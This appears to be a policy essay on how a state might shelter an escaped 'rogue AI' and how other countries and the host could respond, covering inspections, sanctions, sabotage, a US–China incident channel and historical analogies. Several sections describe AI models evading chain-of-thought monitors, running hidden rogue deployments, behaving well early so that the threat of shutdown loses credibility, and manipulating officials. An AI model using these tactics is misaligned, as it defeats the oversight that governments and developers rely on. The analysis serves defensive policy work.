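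A host state might be able to prove to inspectors that a particular server has been erased, using a method similar to the *proof of secure erasure* that the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described for small devices in 2010. The inspector sends a device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for the data back. If the device returns all of it, there was no room left for anything else. This would not prove that the host had shown the inspectors every server.

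Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than inspectors searching for an AI would, because nobody can copy uranium. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors compared its production records with the uranium it still had and found no sign that it was hiding any.

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without inspectors present, so it couldn't prove later that they were gone. The sanctions continued for years, and in 2003 the United States invaded, partly because it believed Iraq still had stockpiles of them. A government that deleted a rogue AI in secret, perhaps to avoid admitting that it ever had one, could also be unable to prove the deletion and face continued sanctions or an invasion.

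A useful demand would therefore include steps that outsiders can check. A stored copy of the AI does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips, so the host could let inspectors monitor its AI chips. It could also hand over its records of what the AI did and let inspectors question the engineers. None of this would prove that every copy was gone, but it would make a hidden copy harder to use. If the AI had already published its weights, as Agent-4 does, deleting the host's copy would achieve much less.

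### Inspections, chips and sanctions

Inspections would need a full list of sites, a way to tell which model was running, and some trust from the host. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day check a data centre without revealing its other secrets, but they call the idea speculative. Until then, a host would worry that the inspectors were spies. American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to spy on Saddam Hussein's government, and an army data centre would be just as tempting a target.

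*Denying chips* requires less cooperation from the host. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track shipments, keep inventories of advanced chips and use chips that can report their location. The United States has been tightening its chip controls for other reasons. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) covers the latest restrictions, including a 16 November rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using American AI chips in third countries' data centres. An escaped AI might rent computers through similar intermediaries.

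These controls could keep a host from expanding, but a server that is already running may last for years. The controls would also need China's help as its own chips improve. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that President Trump acknowledged China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to sell them. A host refused by Nvidia might then buy from Huawei.

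*Sanctions* work only if the host has something to lose, and the Taliban had little. They also need a clear condition for ending. If nobody can prove that the AI is gone, the countries imposing sanctions may never feel safe lifting them, and a host that expects this has little reason to cooperate. One solution would be to suspend the sanctions once the host's chips are monitored and restore them automatically if it cheats. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had such a mechanism, called *snapback*, which restored UN sanctions in September 2025 without letting Russia or China veto them.

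### Sabotage

Sabotage has worked against an isolated site before. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010, even though the plant's control systems weren't connected to the internet. Somebody probably carried the worm in on a USB stick. But Iran replaced the machines, and the worm spread to computers in many other countries.

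Sabotaging a rogue AI would take as much patience as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, and some way into the building where the AI runs. The saboteurs would also have to damage the backups, or the host could restore the weights from them. Unlike a centrifuge, an AI that is good at hacking might find the malware before it does any damage. A host that had denied having the AI would find it awkward to complain about the attack, which would help the saboteurs.

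Nobody knows how a government would respond. Generous and colleagues point out that the red lines for attacks on AI infrastructure are unclear and that much would depend on how heavily the host's army relied on the system. They recommend agreeing on rules before a crisis.

### RAND's options of last resort

If copies of the AI had spread around the world, attacking one host state wouldn't be enough. Michael Vermeer's 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an AI that has spread this widely, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. Vermeer chose to evaluate options with global reach that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone.

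| Option | What it could achieve | Damage and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics and power grids | It would cripple systems that people need, and other nuclear powers might take it for a first strike. Buildings could shield many of the computers |
| Shutting down the internet | It could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate | It would disrupt finance, public safety and infrastructure. A capable AI might find other routes, and no copy would be deleted |
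| "Digital vermin" | Programs that copy themselves could use up the computing power the AI needs | The idea is speculative, and the programs might be hard to remove afterwards |
| Hunter-killer AI | A specialised AI could find copies and delete them | It would have to be strong enough to win but still obey people, and it could itself get out of control |

An attack using nuclear electromagnetic pulses would take many weapons. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless metal building could also weaken the pulse by a factor of ten.

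Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable. He thinks the AI tools have a better chance than the others, but nobody has built them. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing one.

These options would work even less well against an AI hosted by a state. An AI on an isolated server doesn't need the internet, and a hunter-killer AI might have no way to reach it. Vermeer says that if authorities can identify the target, cutting the power to a data centre would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. But if a state is hosting the AI, foreign governments would have to either persuade that state to cut the power or attack the state.

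### The case for force and the risk of a mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the strongest case for force in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, including its builders. They want countries to stop the race and put AI chips under international monitoring. If a country built a dangerous data centre anyway, they think other countries should warn it, then sabotage the site or, if necessary, bomb it, even if that country had nuclear weapons. They consider a superintelligence more dangerous than the war that might follow.

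Their argument depends on the AI being that dangerous. It would justify very little against a system like the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and a foreign government might not know which kind it was facing. An attack would also have to destroy every copy. If a host keeps copies at five sites, and an attacker has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of destroying all five is only about 33 per cent. If even one copy survives, the AI still exists after an attack on its host.

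The attacker might also choose the wrong building, because even a good test can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose intelligence agencies are watching 1,000 data centres, five of which contain a rogue AI. A test that catches 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would produce about 24 alarms, of which only four or five would be correct. Analysts could narrow the list with other evidence.

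A government that attacks a site suspected of hosting an AI could hit the wrong target. The United States may have made this kind of mistake in 1998, when it destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan on the same day as its missile strikes on al-Qaeda's camps. It believed, largely because of a soil sample, that the factory was involved in making nerve gas. Many experts later doubted this, and the factory had made much of Sudan's medicine. Sudan couldn't respond with a similar attack, but a nuclear-armed country might.

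A rogue AI could increase the risk of mistakes by planting evidence. Generous and colleagues warn that AI could hide who was behind an attack by flooding investigators with false information. A rogue AI would have more time to spread if its pursuers were fighting each other.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players had to work out what the attack meant for American security before recommending a response. If they had suspected a state of hosting the agents, they would also have had to decide how sure they needed to be before recommending action against it.

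Using force is easiest to justify when the attacker knows of a single large site, has strong evidence that the AI there is building a successor, and has seen the host refuse other solutions. The attacker would also need to warn other nuclear powers without giving the host time to move the AI's weights.

### Rewards and amnesty

Other countries could offer a host something better than the AI, as the United States does with the Sovereign Compute Fund in Veld's scenario. Access to a good commercial model might be enough for a host that mainly wants protection from hackers, but a host that wants to attack its rivals would be harder to satisfy.

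An amnesty might work better for a government that became a host by accident. A ministry could steal a model, discover that it was pursuing its own goals, and keep quiet because reporting it would mean admitting to the theft. Other countries could promise not to punish governments that reported such a model within, say, 30 days, handed over their records and accepted inspections. The deadline would be meant to discourage a government from using the AI for years and confessing only when investigators got close.

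Competition law is a possible model. In the United States, only the first company to report an illegal price-fixing cartel can escape criminal prosecution, so each member has a reason to confess before the others do. If several countries were hosting copies of the same AI, offering the best terms to the first to report could make them suspicious of one another. The offer would be less effective if there was only one host, or if the AI was reading the government's messages and could stop the report.

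Governments could also offer asylum to individuals who share information about the AI. An engineer who works on the server may know more about the AI's copies than the host state's president does, and may accept such an offer. But the host could still punish his relatives at home.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China would be the most important partners in any common response, since they lead in AI and together have great influence over most possible hosts. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The American announcement is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both governments' descriptions, which are nearly identical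 except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

The two governments still had to work out the details. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that the United States was preparing a proposal. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models.

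Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the two leaders announced no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such an agreement could matter to a host that let a rogue AI choose targets, but Bessent was talking about the two countries' own armies.

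Specialists disagree about when the United States and China should warn each other of an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects that it would take a more serious incident, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

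Neither trigger is well suited to the case of a sheltered AI. A warning would be most useful as soon as a model escaped, before it had found a host or hurt anyone. But the country that lost the model would be admitting a serious failure and telling its main rival that valuable weights were loose, and the rival's spies might start looking for them. The two governments would need to agree beforehand that neither would keep a model the other had reported missing.

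The channel could also prevent a war by letting one side explain an attack on a third country before the other misreads it. It would need a way to confirm that each message came from the other government, since a rogue AI might try to forge messages.

### Rules agreed in advance

After the September 11 attacks, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which requires every country to "deny safe haven" to people who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts. A similar resolution could require governments to report an escaped AI, stop supplying it with computers and let inspectors in. It wouldn't need every country's signature, but any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it, including Russia, which is a plausible host.

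Existing proposals for AI treaties mostly aim to stop countries from building superintelligence. The draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, would require monitoring of groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of eight top chips from 2024. A host running one copy on the eight-chip server described earlier could stay within both limits. A treaty against sheltering a rogue AI would therefore have to ban sheltering itself as well as limit chips.

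The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves another gap. It legally binds the countries that ratify it, but doesn't require them to apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government that took in a rogue AI would almost certainly say it was doing so to protect national security.

The politics are also difficult. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The next day he told reporters that the United States and China could develop safeguards together, Global Times reports. He might accept a U.S.-Chinese agreement not to shelter each other's escaped models more easily than a new global body, and such an agreement would give both countries a reason to press any third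 country that sheltered one.

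## Who would control whom

Foreign threats and offers can change what a host government does, but they help only if that government can still make the AI obey. Hosts of human guests could watch them, punish them, replace them, isolate them, or rely on their having nowhere else to go. The table compares how well these methods worked on people with how well they might work on an AI.

| Guest | Watching | Punishing | Replacing | Isolating | Alternatives elsewhere |
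|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's hackers | Loose, but the FSB could find them | Arrest, or pressure on relatives | Easy, since there were many others | Little use, because they worked online | Few, as they risked arrest abroad |
| Defectors | Close, though the CIA misjudged what it saw | Confinement, or a return home | Easy once the host's own experts had learned from them | Easy, on an island or in a cell | Few |
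| A. Q. Khan | Almost none for over 20 years | Politically costly, because he was a national hero | Hard while Pakistan was building its bomb | House arrest, after the designs had spread | Partners and customers in several countries |
| Al-Qaeda | Partial | Expulsion, at the cost of money and fighters | Hard during a civil war | Omar moved bin Laden to Kandahar, with little effect | Few |
| A rogue AI | Full records that people may not understand | Shutdown or retraining, but only of the host's copies | An open-weight model, if one is good enough | Easy, but the AI becomes less useful | Copies in other countries, and other governments |

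Watching the guest mattered less than whether the host could manage without it. Russia seldom knew what its hackers did from day to day but still kept control of them, while the CIA watched Nosenko for three and a half years and misjudged him. Bin Laden had almost as few places to go as a Russian hacker, but Omar couldn't restrain him because the Taliban needed his money and fighters. An AI could begin like the hackers, as one useful tool among several, and become as necessary to its host as al-Qaeda was to the Taliban.

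None of these guests tried to govern the host's country. The Palestinian armed groups in Jordan came close to doing so.

### The Palestinian armed groups in Jordan

After 1948, Jordan more than doubled its population by taking in about 500,000 Palestinian refugees and annexing the West Bank. In June 1967 it lost the West Bank to Israel, and more refugees crossed the Jordan River. Palestinian guerrillas, known as *fedayeen*, used Jordan as a base for attacks on Israel. King Hussein, who shared their enemy, at first gave them training sites and other help.

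In March 1968 Israeli troops raided Karameh, the village where Yasser Arafat's group Fatah had its headquarters. The Jordanian army and the fedayeen both fought hard, but the fedayeen got most of the credit and attracted many recruits. By November, according to the May 1970 CIA memo *King Husayn's Dilemma Growing Sharper*, armed fedayeen were setting up roadblocks in the centre of the capital, Amman, detaining civilians and collecting taxes. A clash with the government that month ended in an agreement that formally put them under its control but allowed them some autonomy in practice. In August 1969 the fedayeen's own military police managed the crowds at anti-American demonstrations while Jordan's police stood aside.

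Hussein tried to restore order by decree in February 1970. Clashes killed 60 people, and he suspended the decrees within two days. The fedayeen then issued very similar rules that they would enforce themselves. The settlement that followed left open who would enforce the rules, and the king did not respond when the fedayeen ignored it.

Hussein had good reasons to delay acting against the fedayeen. Israel's reprisals against Jordan for their raids weakened the authority he needed to stop them. *Pulling the Strings* (Ashton, 2006) describes how he could neither ignore the fedayeen's popularity nor risk alienating the army that kept him on the throne. He also feared that the army would split between Jordanians and Palestinians. Iraqi troops had been in Jordan since the 1967 war and might have fought alongside the fedayeen. When Lebanon tried to restrict the fedayeen on its own territory in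 1969, the attempt brought down the cabinet and left them freer than before.

Each retreat gave the king time but made him look weaker. The CIA expected the fedayeen's political power to keep growing and thought firm action might be the king's only hope of regaining the initiative. But the delay also gave the fedayeen's high-handed behaviour time to turn some Jordanians against them, including successful Palestinians with businesses to protect.

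By the summer of 1970 the army was losing patience with the fedayeen. Without orders, one tank battalion left its post to attack them, and Hussein had to stop it in person. In September a radical group, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, tried to kill him. It then hijacked four airliners and took three of them to a desert airstrip in Jordan with hundreds of hostages.

The Jordanian army attacked the fedayeen in Amman on 17 September and met stronger resistance than its generals had expected. On 20 September a Syrian armoured brigade crossed the border with its tanks repainted in Palestinian markings. The Jordanians fell back at first, but two days later their air force and army forced the Syrians to retreat. A ceasefire followed within a week. The army resumed its campaign in 1971 and defeated the last large group of fedayeen that July. Many of the survivors moved to Lebanon.

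Several things let the king win:

- *The army held together.* It had about 50,000 soldiers, against the 8,000 to 10,000 fedayeen the CIA had counted in May, although other estimates of the fedayeen are much higher. Only about 300 soldiers defected.
- *The fedayeen were divided.* There were around 30 groups, and the CIA considered their rivalry perhaps the strongest factor in the king's favour. Kissinger, in *Options in Jordan*, a memo he wrote for President Nixon as national security adviser, thought that the less ideological groups could make common cause with the government.
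- *Syria held back its air force.* The usual explanation is a power struggle in Damascus. Hafez al-Asad, who commanded the air force, later said that he had wanted to protect the guerrillas without escalating the war.
- *Other countries gave limited help.* Hussein asked through Britain for Israeli air strikes, and Israel moved forces near the border. Ashton thinks that historians have given Israel and the United States too much credit, because Jordan's own forces repelled the Syrians and expelled the guerrillas.

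A government sheltering a rogue AI might not have the advantages Hussein had over the fedayeen. The fedayeen were split into 30 rival groups, and copies of one model would probably have less to quarrel about. Hussein could also see the fedayeen's power growing, because they put roadblocks outside his ministries. An AI could gain as much influence through routine work that nobody outside the ministries would notice.

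Hussein's army could fight without the fedayeen, but his communications were a problem. Ashton reports that the fedayeen sometimes intercepted the American ambassador's telephone calls to the king, and that a British intelligence officer had set up the king's only secure line. If a rogue AI ran a country's networks, the president might be unable to tell engineers to turn it off without the AI finding out.

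### How the threat to switch it off becomes empty

An AI could become very difficult to remove without seizing power, because its host might give it one job after another for sensible reasons. A state under constant cyberattack would probably start with cyberdefence. The AI would find and repair weaknesses faster than people can, so the government would move its specialists to other work. After a few months, switching the AI off would leave the country's networks exposed.

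The host might next use the AI for intelligence analysis, since it already reads the network traffic. Officials would then depend on it for much of what they knew about foreign threats, including foreign warnings about the AI itself. If the host later let the AI choose targets for drones and missiles, shutting it down during a war could cause the host to lose.

Governments are already giving AI work of this kind, though with models they obtained legally. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American military runs AI on classified networks. American agencies use it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and reportedly to identify targets in live operations. The rules meant to catch disloyal staff mostly refer to "a person", so they may not cover an AI with the same access. Three of the paper's four authors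 work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, so they have a professional interest in more testing. But anyone can check their claim about the wording of the rules, because the rules are published.

An example with invented numbers shows how a host's threat to switch an AI off can stop being believable. Suppose a shutdown would prevent six units of harm but would itself do the host one unit of harm in the first month, two in the second, and so on as the AI takes over more work. In month two, the host would come out four units ahead by switching the AI off, so the threat is believable. In month five, it would gain only one unit. From month six, it would gain nothing, so the threat is no longer believable, even though the host could still switch the AI off.

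The threat loses its credibility sooner if officials doubt that the AI will cause the harm. If they think the chance is even, the expected harm is three, and the threat is not credible from month three onward. A disloyal AI that understood this would have a reason to behave well at the start, because good behaviour lowers the officials' estimate of the danger while the losses from a shutdown keep growing.

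If a host also kept enough trained staff to halve the monthly increase in the disruption a shutdown would cause, its threat to shut the AI down would last longer, until month twelve. Switching the AI off for a day each month would keep those staff in practice and show how disruptive a real shutdown would be. Such drills would be unpopular, because an official who turned off the cyberdefences just before an attack would be blamed, but would get no credit for preventing a betrayal that never happened.

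### Testing the host's advantages

A host state starts with four advantages over an AI running on its servers. It controls the power supply, and it can run copies of the AI in isolation, retrain it, and use another AI to check it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that all four are useful, but that some are becoming less reliable.

Cutting the power would probably still have worked against the agents that METR studied in the spring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

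This is only partly reassuring for a host, because a ministry would have fewer specialists than OpenAI or Google and could search only its own machines. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and developers have released more capable models since then.

METR's other findings suggest that the agents of early 2026 would have been bad at conspiring. They were noticeably weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent than at software work that is easy to check. On hard tasks, they often deceived people or did things they weren't allowed to do so that they could finish, or appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

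Isolating an AI keeps it away from the internet but not from the people who work with it, so the host also has to worry about what the AI tells them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. AI changed people's opinions on British policy more than champion debaters did, and it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

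The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it could deliver. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and short messages, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A host could impose similar limits on an isolated AI, which would slow its work, but the AI would then be about as persuasive as a champion debater, so it would still pose some risk.

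Most of the effect on people's opinions had also faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later. That may not help a host much, because its engineers would talk to the AI every day, whereas the people in the experiments had only short conversations with an unfamiliar one. But the engineers would know that the AI might be trying to manipulate them, and persuading a guard to break the law is very different from changing someone's view on a policy. Specialists disagree about how serious the danger is. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers to rank five ways persuasion might weaken human control of AI, and the answers varied widely.

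Retraining can make a model behave better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports on a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal tasks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model when it came out in September, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes throughout Astra's training, from its initial training data to how the company graded its work. A host that had only the finished weights could repeat the later stages of training but not the first.

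The host would also need to know whether the retraining had worked. Developers often check a model by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In the spring, METR thought this monitoring would probably work because the most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks. By September, OpenAI was reporting that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating.

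OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra sometimes succeeded. These tests measure Astra's ability to evade monitoring rather than its tendency to do so. OpenAI says Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. But ability matters more to a host state than to most customers, because a rogue AI might have its own reasons to hide its reasoning.

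A change in design could make monitoring even harder. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than ordinary language, a small step towards the private code Agent-4 thinks in. OpenAI researchers said the first press report on this had caused undue alarm, since the company had limited its use of the technique. But one of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote separately that he was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability. He said monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack, a technology news site.

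A second AI can read far more of the first AI's records than people can. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and he disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Anthropic would have caught him almost immediately if it had also been monitoring his notes, as it could with a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat, a judgement that depends partly on the models' reasoning staying readable.

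Any system that checks the escaped AI has to be independent of it. A host state could use another developer's open-weight model on separate machines, but that model might be less capable than the escaped AI. If the escaped AI already ran the ministry's cyberdefences, it might also have access to the checker's computers. In Veld's scenario, the AI that DeepCent assigns to study Agent-4 becomes Agent-4's ally.

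### Four possible outcomes

The relationship between a host and a rogue AI could end up in one of four ways:

- *The host is in control.* It can stop or change the AI, and is willing to do so.
- *They depend on each other.* The AI needs the host's chips and protection, and the host needs the AI's work, so each puts up with things it dislikes.
- *The AI is in control behind the government.* Ministers still sign the orders, but the AI decides what they know and which choices they see.
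- *They break openly.* The host tries to shut the AI down, or the AI acts against the host.

Who would control whom depends largely on how capable the AI is. No state is known to have sheltered or adopted a rogue AI, so the table's entries are judgements based on the human cases and the evidence from 2026.

| Outcome | AI like the agents of 2026 | AI as good as leading human experts at most work | AI far better than any human |
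|---|---|---|---|
| Host in control | Most likely, if the host has competent engineers | Possible, if the host limits the AI's work and keeps its own staff in practice | Unlikely, unless retraining has given the AI goals that suit the host |
| Mutual dependence | Possible in a state with few specialists of its own | Most likely, once the AI runs important systems | Probably brief, until the AI has other computers or hosts |
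| AI in control behind the government | Unlikely, because the agents are weak at strategy and stealth | Possible, if a ruler gets most of his information from the AI | Most likely, if its goals differ from the host's |
| Open break | The host can probably stop its own copies | Dangerous for both, with an uncertain result | The host would probably lose |

A state hosting one of the least capable AI systems could lose control of it mainly through carelessness. Pakistan let Khan approve his own security clearance, and a ministry could make a similar mistake by letting an AI manage its own permissions. The host could usually recover by cutting the power, but it could not shut down copies running elsewhere.

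Mutual dependence becomes more likely as the AI gets better, because the host gives it more important work. The arrangement could last for years, much as the Taliban and al-Qaeda put up with each other. It would be least stable when one side expected the other to become stronger. The AI might gain from waiting while its host grew more dependent on it, or it might lose its value as rival models improved.

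That expectation could turn dependence into an open break. By September 1970 both Hussein and the fedayeen could see that their arrangement wouldn't last. Jordan's former intelligence chief later claimed that Fatah had backed a plan to move against the king on 19 September, two days after the army attacked. Arafat's deputy denied that Fatah wanted to take over. Whichever account is true, each side had reason to fear that waiting would let the other strike first. A host planning a shutdown and an AI reading the host's messages could be in the same position.

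If an AI secretly controlled its host government, this would be the hardest outcome to recognise. A very capable AI might not need to break with its host, because it could get what it wanted by giving advice that officials believed was sound. Agent-4's hosts never saw an open break, because their AI made a deal without them. Officials who suspected something similar could order a shutdown drill and see whether it took place. If the drill kept being postponed for convincing reasons supplied by the AI, they might already have lost control.
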